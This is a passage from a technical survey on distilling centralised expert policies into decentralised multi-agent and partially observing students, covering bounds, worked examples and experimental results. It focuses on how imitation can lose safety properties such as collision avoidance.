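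The theorem is also limited because the messages depend only on what the agents observe. In the original doorway, neither robot can read the priority bit, so communication cannot reveal it. If the expert uses anything beyond the team's combined observations, part of the floor remains even with communication. Messages also have to arrive in time. In CESMA's experiments, a message sent at one step reaches the other agents at the next. That is fast enough for announcing a fixed destination, but a warning about a sudden swerve could come too late.

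The theorem guarantees that suitable messages exist, and the students still have to learn them. The expert cannot demonstrate any, because it observes everything and has no reason to talk to itself. Lin and colleagues get around this by treating the sender and the receiver as one network joined at the message:

1. The sender turns its observation into a message.
2. The receiver combines the message with its own observation and chooses an action.
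3. The expert's label shows whether that action was right.
4. The training algorithm passes the receiver's error back through the message and adjusts the sender's weights.

A sender trained by reward alone has a harder task, because a low reward does not show whether the message was wrong or the receiver misread it.

*Decentralization of Multiagent Policies* (2019) also trains messages and decisions together, using a small number of network activations as the links between agents. *Learning Decentralized Controllers for Robot Swarms with Graph Neural Networks* (Tolstaya et al.) trains local controllers to imitate a centralised one while exchanging information with nearby robots, which pass it on. In its flocking task, information relayed over several hops helped more when the robots moved faster or had a smaller communication radius.

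### Rewards and collisions in CESMA's experiments

Most of the tests use a simulated plane where three or six agents must spread out to cover the same number of landmarks. Each agent observes where the landmarks and the other agents are, but not how fast the others are moving. With three agents, the expert needed around 50,000 episodes to reach a reward of −350. Distillation brought the local students above −355 in about 7,000 more episodes, for a total of about 57,000. MADDPG, which trains local policies directly using a value estimate based on all the agents' observations, took about 80,000 episodes to reach the same level, and sometimes more than 100,000.

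The students could not have succeeded in the communication tasks without messages. In one task, a speaker knows which of three landmarks is the goal, and a listener who cannot observe the goal has to go there. In another, three agents each know the others' destinations but not their own. The students matched the expert's reward in both. Agents that learned independently by reinforcement learning settled on a wrong solution.

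Lin and colleagues also tried an eight-against-eight battle in the strategy game StarCraft II, where each unit can see only a limited distance. The local students won about as often as their expert, and sometimes won every battle. So a floor can exist in principle but be too small to visibly affect performance.

These experiments give little evidence about safety, because the paper reports reward without a separate collision rate. Agents can bump into each other and bounce off, and the reward falls by 1 for each step with a collision. The five-point difference between −350 and −355 equals the penalty for five such steps in a 25-step episode. A team that covered the landmarks slightly less well than the expert could therefore receive the same reward as a team that collided in a fifth of all steps. The students do not observe their neighbours' speed, which they would need to anticipate a collision.

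Another experiment shows more clearly how a safety property can disappear while reward rises. To keep the number of joint actions manageable, Lin and colleagues trained an expert for six agents that could move only one of them at a time. Most of the expert's labels were therefore "do nothing", so they gave extra weight to the labels that called for movement. The distilled students learned to move simultaneously and earned more reward than the expert. That was welcome in this game, but in a warehouse where only one robot may move at a time, to prevent collisions, the same students would have broken the rule, and the violation would not have shown up in their reward.

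### IGM-DA: keeping the loss out of the expert's training

CESMA trains an expert that observes everything and accepts some loss when distilling it into students with local observations. Many other methods for teams train the local policies from the start and split the value of a joint action into one value per agent, so that each agent's best choice is also its part of the best joint action. *Rethinking Individual Global Max in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Jin and Tang, 2022) proves that this split is lossy when the state and the best joint action change but an agent's observation does not.

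They also argue that the loss builds up during training. Reinforcement learning estimates the value of each step from the estimated value of the next one, so an error at one step affects the estimates for all earlier steps. If the split adds the same error e at each of 100 steps and each step discounts the future by 1%, the first estimate is off by about 63e.

IGM-DA first learns the values from the full state, so missing observations do not affect that stage. DAgger then trains local students to copy the expert's choices, and the information loss enters the estimate once, at this step. Unlike CESMA's expert, which is already trained, IGM-DA's expert keeps learning while the students collect data, so it gets practice in the situations they reach.

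The students lose as much information as before. Hong and colleagues show that the best student scores each action by how often the expert chooses it across all the states that produce the same observation. If "go" is right in nine of those states and causes a crash in the tenth, the student chooses "go" in all ten. The deployed team also lacks this information at every step, so the floor in DAgger's bound must still be multiplied by T.

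An extreme test of IGM-DA reduced the sight range in StarCraft II to zero, so each unit knew only its own condition and its available actions. The table gives win rates in percent for three existing algorithms, without and with IGM-DA.

| Algorithm | Eight Marines against eight | Three Stalkers against five Zealots | Average of six battles |
|---|---|---|---|
| QMIX | 98.3 → 99.2 | 1.9 → 43.9 | 47.8 → 68.9 |
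| QPLEX | 98.7 → 99.6 | 18.9 → 31.6 | 41.0 → 63.1 |
| DMIX | 99.4 → 99.8 | 3.3 → 40.6 | 50.4 → 67.0 |

Blindness barely affected performance in the first battle but severely reduced it in the second, so the size of the loss depends on the task as much as on the sensors. With the normal sight range of nine, IGM-DA did not reliably improve results, and against the five Zealots it made them worse. Hong and colleagues attribute the decline to the extra training needed for a second set of policies.

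### How much local data reveals about the expert's decision

Knowing the size of the loss before training would be useful. Dobbe, Fridovich-Keil and Tomlin (2017), in *Fully Decentralized Policies for Multi-Agent Systems*, treat decentralisation as a compression problem. The expert's action depends on the whole state, and the student has to reconstruct that action from a small part of the state. Rate-distortion theory, the branch of information theory that deals with lossy compression, gives the smallest average error achievable with a given amount of information.

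The information an agent has about the expert's action for it, uᵢ*, is the mutual information between uᵢ* and the agent's local data xᵢ, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. No processing of xᵢ can increase this quantity, so the resulting lower bound on error applies to every student, regardless of the training method. In the doorway, a robot's position provides zero bits of information about the priority bit, so the smallest possible error rate is 1/2. A sensor that read the bit correctly 89% of the time would provide about half a bit, and a robot with half a bit per encounter must choose wrongly at least 11% of the time.

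For continuous actions, Dobbe and colleagues derive an exact formula when the local data and the expert's actions follow a joint Gaussian distribution. The smallest total squared error is

D* = Σᵢ σᵢ²·(1 − ρᵢ²)

where σᵢ² is the variance of the expert's action for agent i, and ρᵢ is its correlation with what that agent observes. A correlation of 0.9 leaves 19% of the variance unexplained, and a correlation of 0.5 leaves 75%. The best student also becomes more timid as the correlation falls, because its actions vary only ρᵢ times as much as the expert's. With ρᵢ = 0.5, a student whose own measurement is two standard deviations above normal corrects by only one standard deviation of the expert's action. This minimises the average squared error, but it could be dangerous when a rare situation calls for a strong response.

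CESMA's Theorem 2 describes messages that remove the lower bound on the error entirely. Dobbe and colleagues consider an agent that can receive data from only a few others. It should choose the group whose data, combined with its own, have the most mutual information with the expert's action. This gives the lowest bound on the error, though in general a given student isn't guaranteed to reach it. The most informative partner is often one whose data differ from the agent's own, since a neighbour with nearly identical readings adds little.

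This rule has a weakness if the aim is safety, because mutual information gives little weight to rare events. An emergency that occurs in one step out of 1,000 carries only about 0.011 bits per step, so a partner that could warn of it may rank below one that helps with routine adjustments. Dobbe and colleagues allow for other measures of error, including task loss, but leave this to later work. They also acknowledge that the best decentralised policy may look nothing like the central one, as with the doorway pair in which A always goes first.

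The main test had an explicit safety constraint, which was to keep voltages within 5% of 120 volts in a simulated electricity network based on a real one in Arizona. To do this, 53 of the 129 nodes could adjust their reactive power. A central program computed the best settings for past readings, and each node learned to reproduce its own setting from its local consumption and solar generation. On new data, the 53 local policies violated no constraints and were on average 0.15% worse than the central solution, and at most 1.6% worse. The approach may work well here because sunshine and daily routines affect the whole network at once, which would make local readings a good guide to conditions elsewhere.

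The result comes from simulation, so it does not prove that voltages will always stay within limits. The central program also solves each moment separately. Dobbe and colleagues warn that applying the local policies repeatedly could make the network unstable, and leave that problem open.

### Training an expert that the team can copy

A designer can still change the expert when the sensors and messages are fixed. *Communication-Enhanced Tutoring for Efficient Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a central policy and local students at the same time. At each step, either the expert or the students choose the actions, and the students choose more often as training proceeds. The expert's estimates of future reward account for the possibility that the less informed students will act next. The expert can therefore learn to avoid situations that only it could handle, like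 the narrow road between the cliffs.

*Multi-Agent Guided Policy Optimization* (Li, Xie and Lu, 2025) keeps the expert and the students even closer together. Its method, MAGPO, improves a central policy slightly, fits the local students to it, and then resets the central policy to what the students have learned, so the expert stays close to strategies that the team can carry out. Li and colleagues prove that the students' expected return improves with every round, but the proof assumes that every agent observes the full state, and it concerns return rather than safety. They also use the method with partial observations, and it outperformed strong alternatives across 43 tasks. At the doorway, an expert trained in this way could learn to ignore the priority bit and always send A first, which the two robots can copy without error and without exchanging messages.

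## Hidden state: how far a student can fall from an expert that sees more

A robot working alone can also lack information that its expert had. A camera image shows where a walking robot's legs are but not how fast they are moving, while an expert trained in a simulator receives both. Theory for a single student has advanced further than theory for teams. It gives conditions under which a student can stay close to such an expert, and an upper bound on how much more often the student may fail.

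### Copying an average

Suppose a student can represent any rule that uses only its own observation o. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, prove that perfect imitation then gives it this policy:

π_student(a | o) = E[π_expert(a | s) | o]

The right-hand side is an average over all states s that produce observation o, weighted by how often they occur in training. If the expert turns left in 70% of those states and right in the other 30%, the student turns left 70% of the time in each of them. Weihs and colleagues call this difference between student and expert the imitation gap.

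The formula assumes that training minimises cross-entropy, the usual loss when actions are discrete. For motor commands, engineers often minimise squared error instead, and the student then outputs the average of the expert's commands. This can be worse than choosing one of those commands at random. If the expert passes a post on the left or the right depending on something the student can't see, the average command steers the student into the post.

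Averaging can also waste a lot of time. In Weihs and colleagues' Lighthouse example, an agent starts in the middle of a corridor with a goal at one end, and sees only a few squares in each direction. The expert can see where the goal is and walks there. The student averages over the two cases, so it moves left or right at random until an end comes into view. If the ends are 10 squares away and the student sees one square ahead, this takes 81 steps on average, compared with 9 if it picks a direction and keeps to it.

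In a two-dimensional version, Weihs and colleagues varied how far the expert and the student could see, and trained 25 students for each combination. Students that could see as far as their expert were nearly optimal, but those whose expert saw even slightly farther were much worse. The largest differences in sight did not always produce the worst students.

### The expert never needs to look

*A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) uses a version of the tiger problem in which the reward is 10 for opening the door with gold behind it, −100 for opening the door with the tiger, and −1 for listening. The expert knows where the tiger is, so it opens the right door without listening. A student that copies the expert but can't see the tiger opens a door at random, so it meets the tiger in half of all episodes and averages −45. If listening always reveals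 the tiger's position, a student that listens first never meets the tiger and earns 9 (ignoring any discount for later rewards).

DAgger does not solve this. If the student happens to listen during training, the expert's labels teach it to open the door opposite the growl. But the expert never gives the label "listen", so the student does not learn to listen before opening a door.

The safe action for a student may be one that the expert never takes. *Robust Asymmetric Learning in POMDPs* (Warrington, Lavington et al., 2021) describes an expert that can see the weak patches on a frozen lake and walks straight across. A student that can't see them should go around the lake, but imitation trains it to cross. A driving expert that sees road users hidden from the student can cause a similar problem.

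Weihs and colleagues' Poisoned Doors example shows why further training may not repair the damage. One of four doors needs a long code and always gives a reward of 1. The other three are unlocked, but only one gives a reward of 2, while the others give -2, and the winning door changes every episode. The expert knows which door wins and opens it. The student can't see which door wins, so it learns to pick among the unlocked doors at random, for an average reward of -2/3. To do better by trial and error, it must unlearn this habit and then find the entire code by chance.

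Their remedy, ADVISOR, mixes imitation with reinforcement learning in proportions that depend on the state:

loss(s) = w(s) · imitation loss + (1 − w(s)) · reinforcement-learning loss

The method sets w by training an auxiliary policy on the student's observations, using imitation alone. If this policy confidently reproduces the expert's action, the student's observations contain the information it needs, and w is close to 1. Otherwise w falls towards 0 and the student learns mainly from reward. Specifically, w = exp(−α·d), where d is the distance between the expert's and the auxiliary policy's action probabilities and α is a tunable constant.

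ADVISOR earned the full reward of 1 in Poisoned Doors, compared with −0.59 for imitation and 0 for reinforcement learning. In a simulated home where a robot had to reach a given position, it succeeded in 88.2% of episodes, against 76.7% for imitation and 79.0% for reinforcement learning. When the robot had to find a type of object instead, reinforcement learning finished slightly ahead, at 31.6% against 29.9%, though ADVISOR had been about twice as successful after a tenth of the training. In a gridworld with rivers of lava, the experimenters made the expert give random advice near the goal, and ADVISOR still scored 0.94 out of 1, compared with 0.02 for pure imitation.

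The weighting can weaken the expert's warnings about rare dangers. With KL divergence as the distance and an expert that always takes the same action in a given state, w equals p^α, where p is the probability that the auxiliary policy gives to that action. Suppose, as in the IGM-DA example, that "go" is right in nine of ten equally common look-alike states and causes a crash in the tenth. With α = 1, each "go" label gets a weight of 0.9 and the "stop" label gets 0.1, so the imitation loss favours going by 81 to 1 instead of 9 to 1. The student then has to learn about the danger from the reward, which must include a large enough penalty for a crash. Weihs and colleagues mention an alternative that uses the largest mismatch among all states that look alike. It would give all ten states a low weight, so the student would learn what to do mostly from the reward.

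### Good sensors and a bad copy

Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information*, show that distillation can fail even with fairly good sensors. They measure sensor quality by γ, where two beliefs about the state that differ by some amount must predict observations that differ by at least γ times that amount. At γ = 1 the observation reveals the state. For any smaller γ, they construct a problem with one step, two states and two actions in which the distilled student falls short of the best possible student by almost (1 − γ)/4, on a reward scale from 0 to 1. Collecting more data, collecting it differently or using another standard measure of mismatch between student and expert would not help.

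A simple example produces a loss of this size. A robot inspects pipes that are under pressure half the time, and its gauge is right in 90% of cases, so γ = 0.8. The expert knows the true pressure and opens the hatch only if the pipe is empty, which saves a few seconds. The deterministic student closest to the expert follows the gauge. It disagrees with the expert in 10% of cases, and in 5% of all cases it opens a hatch under pressure. A student that never opens the hatch is safe and loses only a few seconds, but it disagrees with the expert half the time. The imitation loss is therefore much lower for the dangerous student than for the safe one.

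Cai and colleagues also identify a condition, called the deterministic filter condition, under which distillation provably works. The first observation must reveal the first state, and after that the previous state, the last action and the new observation must together determine the new state. A single camera image may be consistent with several states, as long as the previous state and last action rule out all but one. The condition covers problems in which a fixed number of recent observations reveals the state, even if that number is unknown.

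Under this condition, the student can learn a decoder from the simulator's record of true states. When deployed, it decodes the first state, uses each decoded state to decode the next, and at each step takes the action the expert would take in the decoded state. Cai and colleagues prove that the training required grows only polynomially with the numbers of states, actions and observations and with the horizon. If the probability of any decoding error during an expert episode is at most ε, the student loses at most T·ε in total reward. By the same argument, the probability of a failure, which counts only once per episode, increases by at most ε.

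A gauge that is sometimes wrong violates the condition, and so does an unreliable growl. For such problems, Cai and colleagues use asymmetric actor-critic methods, which use the true state during training to estimate how good the student's actions are, then use those estimates to improve the student. Their version weights the estimates by the student's belief. The number of episodes it needs grows polynomially, but its computing time grows somewhat faster than polynomially. Because the student learns from the consequences of its own actions instead of copying the expert's, it could discover that leaving the hatch shut is best.

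### Two errors in what the student believes

Real sensors often come close to revealing the state. Song and colleagues study this case in their 2025 comparison of distillation and reinforcement learning. In their model, which they call a perturbed Block MDP, an observation identifies the state with probability 1 − δ. With probability δ, it comes from an arbitrary distribution and may be misleading, as when something briefly blocks a camera.

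Song and colleagues separate two things that can go wrong. The decodability error at step t is the probability that even the best guess of the current state is wrong:

Dₜ = E[1 − maxₛ bₜ(s)]

Here bₜ is the exact belief given the whole history. If the student is 94% sure of the state, the term in brackets is 0.06.

The belief contraction error measures what a student loses by remembering only its last L observations and actions. It is the average distance between the exact belief and the belief computed from this shorter record, starting from complete ignorance:

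Bₜ(L) = E[Σₛ |bₜ(s) − bₜᴸ(s)|]

The two errors can occur separately. Suppose a robot sees a door code once, at the start of an episode. With its full history, it knows the code and has no decodability error, but if it remembers only the last three steps, it soon forgets the code, which causes belief contraction error. If the hidden state is instead a coin that someone secretly flips before every step, remembering earlier steps doesn't help the robot guess it, so the belief contraction error is zero and the decodability error is 1/2.

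Reinforcement learning mainly needs a small belief contraction error, because it can search for the best action under whatever uncertainty remains. Distillation also needs a small decodability error, because the student learns to copy actions chosen by an expert that had no uncertainty.

### From beliefs to failure probability

Song and colleagues combine the two kinds of error in one bound. It uses the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any event in an episode. If the student acts on an approximate belief b̃, then:

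TV(expert, student) ≤ 2·ΣₜDₜ + ΣₜE[Σₛ |bₜ(s) − b̃ₜ(s)|]

The proof starts from an ideal student that knows the exact belief:

1. At each step, the ideal student draws an imaginary state from its belief and takes the action the expert would take there. This gives the same average over hidden states as in Weihs and colleagues' formula.
2. Given the student's history, the true state and the imaginary one are independent draws from the same belief. They can differ only if at least one of them is not the most likely state, which has a probability of at most 2·(1 − maxₛ bₜ(s)).
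3. Replace the expert with the ideal student one step at a time, as in the proof of DAgger's bound. Each replacement changes the probability of any event by at most 2Dₜ.
4. A real student has an approximate belief, so compare it with the ideal one. The chance that they act differently at step t is at most the distance between their beliefs. Adding up these distances gives the last term.

Because the bound holds for every event in an episode, it holds for "the robot enters an unsafe state at some point":

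P(student fails) ≤ P(expert fails) + 2·ΣₜDₜ + ΣₜE[Σₛ |bₜ(s) − b̃ₜ(s)|]

If beliefs are exact and the decodability error is 0.001 at each of 100 steps, the student's failure probability can exceed the expert's by up to 20 percentage points. A student that always acts on the most likely state would disagree with the expert at most half as often, which reduces the maximum gap to 10 points.

DAgger's bound gives the same 20 points if u = 1 and the imitation error on the student's states is 0.002. With Song and colleagues' version, an engineer can see where part of that error comes from and estimate that part from a model of the sensors before training any student. However, their version has no counterpart to u, so a wrong action adds just as much to the bound even when the expert could easily have corrected it. DAgger's bound may therefore be much tighter for tasks where mistakes are easy to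 correct.

### When memory helps

A longer memory reduces the belief contraction error whatever the system's dynamics. The decodability error depends on whether the hidden state evolves predictably.

If the next state follows with certainty from the current state and action, only the starting state is unknown. Each observation adds information about it, and nothing the system does later can spread the belief out again. Song and colleagues prove that the decodability error then satisfies:

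Dₜ ≤ min{δ, (1728·δ)^((t−1)/6)}

The constant is large, so the bound falls over time only if fewer than about one observation in 1,728 can mislead. If one observation in 10,000 can mislead, 2·ΣDₜ is at most 0.7 percentage points for any horizon. If the bound did not fall, this limit would reach 20 points after 1,000 steps.

A student with limited memory can also lose performance by forgetting. Song and colleagues bound this loss by 2T·√S·(8δ)^(L/2), where S is the number of states. In a system with 100 states, the loss over those 1,000 steps is at most 45 points with a three-step memory and at most 1.3 with a four-step memory.

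Random dynamics remove this advantage. Song and colleagues construct an example in which a fresh hidden bit appears at every step, the expert's action matches it, and the student's sensor misreads it with probability δ. Earlier observations contain no information about the current bit, so memory cannot help. The probability that a student matches all T bits is at most (1 − δ)^T. With δ = 0.001 and T = 100, every student makes a mistake in at least 9.5% of episodes. If a single wrong action is fatal, the student fails in all of those episodes, while the expert never fails.

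Distillation can make this worse. A student that follows its sensor achieves the 9.5% failure rate. A student that reproduces the expert's average behaviour trusts the sensor with probability 0.999 and goes against it otherwise, so it is wrong nearly twice as often at each step. It fails in 18.1% of episodes, close to the 20 points that the bound allows. In seminar slides on the same work, Song and colleagues add that the distilled student loses reward on the order of δ in this example, but on the order of δT if a mistake can lead to a state from which there is no return. Average reward can therefore hide the problem when all mistakes are reversible.

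### Walker, dog and humanoid

Song and colleagues tested these predictions on a simulated two-legged walker, a dog and a humanoid. The students acted on camera images, usually the last three frames. For each body, they trained an expert on the full state and distilled it with DAgger and with behaviour cloning on 2,000 episodes. They also trained students by reinforcement learning on images alone for 50,000 episodes. They repeated each comparison five times.

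The researchers checked how much the images revealed by training networks to predict the state from them. The predictions were poor in the first few steps, and some important quantities remained hard to predict later. Always guessing the average would give an error of about 1. The networks' error was 0.82 for the angular velocity of the left ankle and 0.81 for that of the left hip, but only 0.006 for the angle of the left elbow. Limited training or network size could explain part of the error, but a still image contains much less information about speed than about position.

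With predictable dynamics, DAgger produced the best students for all three bodies, and trained them faster than reinforcement learning. Behaviour cloning was competitive for the walker but not for the dog or the humanoid. Song and colleagues then added random motor noise to every action, with standard deviations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. As the noise increased, reinforcement learning generally improved relative to DAgger, and it was clearly better at the higher levels. For the humanoid, they also varied the number of frames from two to four. The extra frames did not improve the DAgger students, but sometimes improved those trained by reinforcement learning. This fits the theory's prediction that memory can't remove the uncertainty that noise keeps creating, although the benefit for reinforcement learning was smaller than predicted.

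The belief contraction error was a less useful guide to which tasks are hard. It was highest for the dog, yet reinforcement learning came closest to optimal performance on that task. Adding motor noise to the humanoid barely changed the error. Something the theory leaves out must therefore also affect difficulty.

Song and colleagues also varied the episode length from 50 to 450 steps. After correcting for the size of the action errors, they found that behaviour cloning lost a much larger share of the available reward in longer episodes. DAgger also lost a larger share, but the increase was smaller. Foster and colleagues had found little such effect in similar tasks where the student could represent the expert exactly. Missing information is therefore a likely reason why errors grow with episode length, as Rohatgi and colleagues' theory predicts.

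All these comparisons use reward, which depends on both how well a body walks or runs and whether it falls. They support the theory's account of imitation error but don't measure how often a student fails.

### An expert trained with shaky motors

The decodability error counts all uncertainty about the state, even uncertainty that doesn't affect the expert's action. Song and colleagues therefore define an action-prediction error, the probability that the best guess of the expert's action is wrong. This error can replace the decodability error in the first term of the bound.

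A designer can also help the student by training an expert that responds less sharply to small differences in the state, since such an expert is easier to copy. Song and colleagues did this by adding extra motor noise during training. They trained experts at noise levels from 0.1 to 0.5 and distilled each one for use at a level of 0.2. The expert trained at 0.2 performed best at that level when it could see the state, but it did not produce the best student. Some experts trained with more noise had lower action-prediction errors, and their students earned more reward. The improvement was substantial for the humanoid and modest for the dog. The extra training noise did not help when the students' environment had no noise.

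Song and colleagues suggest a mechanism that is also relevant to safety. Suppose a robot has to walk through a gap. An expert with perfect vision and precise motors earns the same reward anywhere inside the gap, so it may pass close to one edge. If its motors are noisy, it does better to aim for the middle, which is also the best target for a student that is slightly wrong about where the gap is. Too much noise can remove this benefit, because at some point no target is safe and the expert's choices may again differ sharply between similar states.

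The method changes the expert once, before distillation, whereas Warrington and colleagues refine it repeatedly in response to the student's behaviour. Repeated refinement would suit the frozen lake better, since an expert with shaky motors might still cross the ice if it could see a wide enough path between the weak patches.

### When past actions reveal the hidden state

A student with memory can use its own past actions as well as its observations. During behaviour cloning, however, the past actions in the data are the expert's, and the expert chose them knowing the hidden state. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) describes the resulting "latching" effect.

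For example, a robot pushes boxes that are heavy or light with equal probability. The expert knows the weight and pushes hard or gently to match. At each step, the student receives a sensor reading that is right 80% of the time. In the expert's demonstrations, the previous push reveals the weight with certainty, so the cloned student learns to ignore the sensor and repeat the previous push from the second step onwards. When deployed, it chooses its first push from a single reading, gets it wrong in 20% of episodes and then repeats the mistake until the episode ends.

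Over 100 steps, this student's imitation error is only 0.002 on the expert's states, where only the first step is uncertain. On its own states, the error is 0.2. It makes an average of 20 wrong pushes per episode, which equals the bound T²·εₑ, so the square is not just the result of a pessimistic proof here, as it sometimes is. More generally, if missing information causes an error of δ on the expert's histories and imperfect training adds ε, behaviour cloning's bound becomes T²(δ + ε).

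DAgger avoids the trap because the student's own past pushes contain no information about the weight beyond what is already in its sensor readings, so it has to learn from the readings. If it always chooses the weight the readings favour, it makes about 0.9 wrong pushes per episode.

Whether this makes the robot safer depends on what counts as a failure. If it takes ten wrong pushes in a row to break a box, the cloned student still breaks a box in 20% of episodes, while the DAgger student does so in fewer than 3%. But if a single wrong push is enough, the cloned student fails in 20% of episodes and the DAgger student in about 25%, because new readings sometimes lead it to abandon a correct choice. No training method can make the first reading more reliable. The robot would need to test the weight before pushing, which the expert never demonstrates.

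Song and colleagues use another way to break the link between past actions and the hidden state in their proof. To train the student's rule for step t, they let the student act normally until shortly before that step, then take random actions for the last L steps, and then record the expert's label. Because those last actions are random, they can't reveal what the expert knew. This method needs a very large amount of data, as the number of episodes in their guarantee includes a factor of A^(3L+1), where A is the number of possible actions. With four actions and a three-step memory (L = 3), this factor is about a million.

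In their locomotion experiments, they left past actions out of the students' input. This is common practice, though successive images may still show what the expert has just done. They say it is unclear whether latching contributed to behaviour cloning's poor results there.

### Inferring what the expert wanted

If a designer can't write down a reward, ADVISOR and reinforcement learning are not available. Vuorio and colleagues' Bayesian method, BIG, infers a reward from the expert's behaviour instead of copying its actions. It also needs a simulator, and works in three phases:

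1. It considers which rewards would make the expert's choices sensible given what the expert could observe. The result is a probability distribution over possible rewards.
2. The designer adds a prior for the cost of exploratory actions that the expert never demonstrated, such as listening at a door.
3. The method computes the best policy for an agent that is uncertain about both the hidden facts and the reward.

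The resulting agent can choose to listen even though no demonstration includes listening. In Vuorio and colleagues' experiments, students trained with BIG explored when they lacked information and otherwise learned to behave optimally from the demonstrations.

A good expert's demonstrations contain no accidents, which is a difficulty for safety. An expert that always finds the gold would behave the same way whether the penalty for meeting the tiger was 10 or 100, so the designer's assumptions have to supply much of the information about how bad the tiger is. Suppose a growl comes from the tiger's door four times in five and each listen carries a penalty of 1. If the penalty for meeting the tiger is 100, the best policy listens until one door is three growls ahead, and meets the tiger in 1.5% of episodes. An agent that believes the penalty is 10 stops when one door is two growls ahead, and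 meets the tiger in 5.9% of episodes.

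## Joint choices that independent students cannot reproduce

A team of students can lose the expert's safety even if each one copies its own part of the expert's behaviour as well as possible. In the doorway example, the expert sends each robot through half the time. If each student reproduces that frequency exactly, but without the priority bit or any messages, their choices are independent coin flips. In a quarter of encounters both wait, and in another quarter both go and collide.

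Adding robots reduces how often each student disagrees with the expert, but it doesn't make the students safer. If ten robots meet at a junction and the expert admits one at random, each student independently enters 10% of the time and disagrees with the expert in only 18% of encounters. Yet two or more robots enter together in 26% of encounters.

### Which losses reveal the danger

Scoring each student separately does not reveal the problem, because each robot's action differs from the expert's half the time whatever it does. "Both always go" therefore has the same error per robot as "A goes, B waits", although the first always causes a collision and the second never does.

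| Students | Error per robot | Log loss per robot | Joint mismatch | KL divergence, students to expert | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A always goes, B always waits | 1/2 | infinite | 1/2 | 1 bit | 0 |
| Each flips a coin | 1/2 | 1 bit | 3/4 | infinite | 1/4 |
| Both always go | 1/2 | infinite | 1 | infinite | 1 |
| Both always wait | 1/2 | infinite | 1 | infinite | 0 |

The logarithmic loss, which is standard in behaviour cloning, favours the coin flips. The safe pair has infinite loss because each robot assigns zero probability to an action that the expert sometimes takes. Scoring the joint action does not change this, because a product policy's joint probability is the product of the individual probabilities, and its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms.

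Joint mismatch puts the safe pair first, but it gives a deadlock the same score as a collision.

The KL divergence in the table averages over the students' joint actions, comparing each action's probability under the students with its probability under the expert (here averaged over the priority bit). It is infinite if the students ever take a joint action that the expert never takes. Among product policies, only "A first" and "B first" have a finite value. Harmless waiting also makes the divergence infinite, so a designer who wants to penalise only collisions has to apply the penalty to the joint action itself.

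Training with squared error again produces an average. If the robots choose a speed between 0 (wait) and 1 (go), each learns 0.5, so both enter the doorway at half speed in every encounter.

### Distilling a teacher that generates joint actions

*Multi-agent Coordination via Flow Matching* (Lee, Lee and Zhang, 2025) uses squared error to distil a central teacher trained on recorded team behaviour. In this method, called MAC-Flow, the teacher starts from random noise, with one block of numbers per agent, and turns it into a joint action like those in the records over several small steps. Each student receives its own observation and its own block of noise, and learns to produce its part of the teacher's action in a single step. The students choose actions about 14.5 times faster than earlier methods based on diffusion models.

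Lee and colleagues bound the damage using the Wasserstein distance W₂, which measures how far the students' joint actions would have to move to match the teacher's distribution. If the value of a joint action changes by at most L per unit of distance, then:

|value of students − value of teacher| ≤ L·W₂ ≤ L·√(distillation loss)

The doorway example shows that this is a weak guide to collisions. With speeds of 0 and 1, the coin-flipping pair is about 0.71 from the expert, while the pair that never collides and the pair that always collides are both 1 away. Since L is at least 1 here, the bound allows the coin-flipping pair 71 percentage points more collisions than the expert, but the true difference is 25 points.

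In a toy task with three agents and three landmarks, the value gap stayed below the bound throughout training. However, the teacher's actions for different agents also became less dependent on each other as the landmark assignments settled. The task therefore provides little evidence about teachers that keep making random choices for the whole team.

### MoSDOT: a cleaner teacher

*Multi-Agent Coordination via Support-Preserving Distillation* traces part of the problem to how such teachers learn. It starts from the averaging that Weihs and colleagues described for hidden states and treats the teammates' noise as an additional hidden variable.

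Ordinary flow matching pairs each noise sample with a recorded joint action at random. If the records contain two good joint actions, training pulls neighbouring noise samples towards different ones, and the teacher sometimes ends up in between. The students then copy those in-between actions. The paper's method, MoSDOT (short for Mode-Support Semi-Discrete Optimal Transport), chooses the pairs more carefully:

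1. It groups the recorded joint actions for each situation into a finite set of modes, where a mode is one action for the whole team.
2. It gives each mode a share of the noise equal to its frequency in the records.
3. It divides the space of noise into one cell per mode, keeping the average squared distance between noise and mode as small as possible.
4. It trains the teacher to carry each noise sample to the mode of its cell, then distils the teacher into local students. Their training also favours joint actions with a high estimated value.

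In the XOR test, two agents earn a reward of 1 for the joint actions (−1, +1) and (+1, −1), and nothing otherwise, as in a doorway without a priority bit. Suppose the teacher chooses the invalid midpoint (0, 0) with probability m and otherwise picks one of the valid pairs at random. Students that independently reproduce each agent's action frequencies have an expected reward of (1 − m)²/2, which is 0.32 when m = 0.2. A perfect teacher raises this to 0.5, but no further, because the students still choose independently.

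A better teacher can also make the students more dangerous. If +1 means "go" and 0 is a harmless hesitation, students trained by the flawed teacher both go, and collide, in 16% of encounters, compared with 25% for students trained by the perfect one. The reward and the collision rate both rise by 56%.

The calculation assumes that the students reproduce the teacher's action frequencies, but training on squared error alone would not produce this result. In this test, MoSDOT's cells depend on which agent drew the larger noise value, and each student receives only its own value. With Gaussian noise, the student that minimises squared error spreads its actions evenly between −1 and +1. Only the part of the training that favours high-value actions could move them back towards −1 and +1.

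### The landmark test

In another test, three agents each have two landmarks of their own and may head for either. An action is valid if it points within 10 degrees of one of that agent's landmarks. The paper compares MoSDOT with ordinary flow matching and two other ways to train a teacher, IMLE and Drifting. It also measures how often the teacher switches an agent to its other landmark when the teammates' noise is redrawn but the agent's own noise stays fixed.

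| Teacher | Valid actions, teacher | Valid actions, students | Switches after redrawing teammates' noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow matching | 85.7% | 84.9% | 0.0% |
| IMLE | 99.1% | 78.4% | 12.9% |
| Drifting | 95.2% | 36.4% | 30.7% |
| MoSDOT | 98.3% | 97.1% | 0.2% |

IMLE's teacher was the most accurate, but its choice for one agent often depended on noise that only the other agents' students would receive. As a result, its students lost about a fifth of their valid actions. The loss was larger for the whole team. After distillation, the share of joint actions in which all three agents' actions were valid fell from 97.3% to 47.1% with IMLE and from 86.3% to 1.0% with Drifting, but only from 95.0% to 91.7% with MoSDOT.

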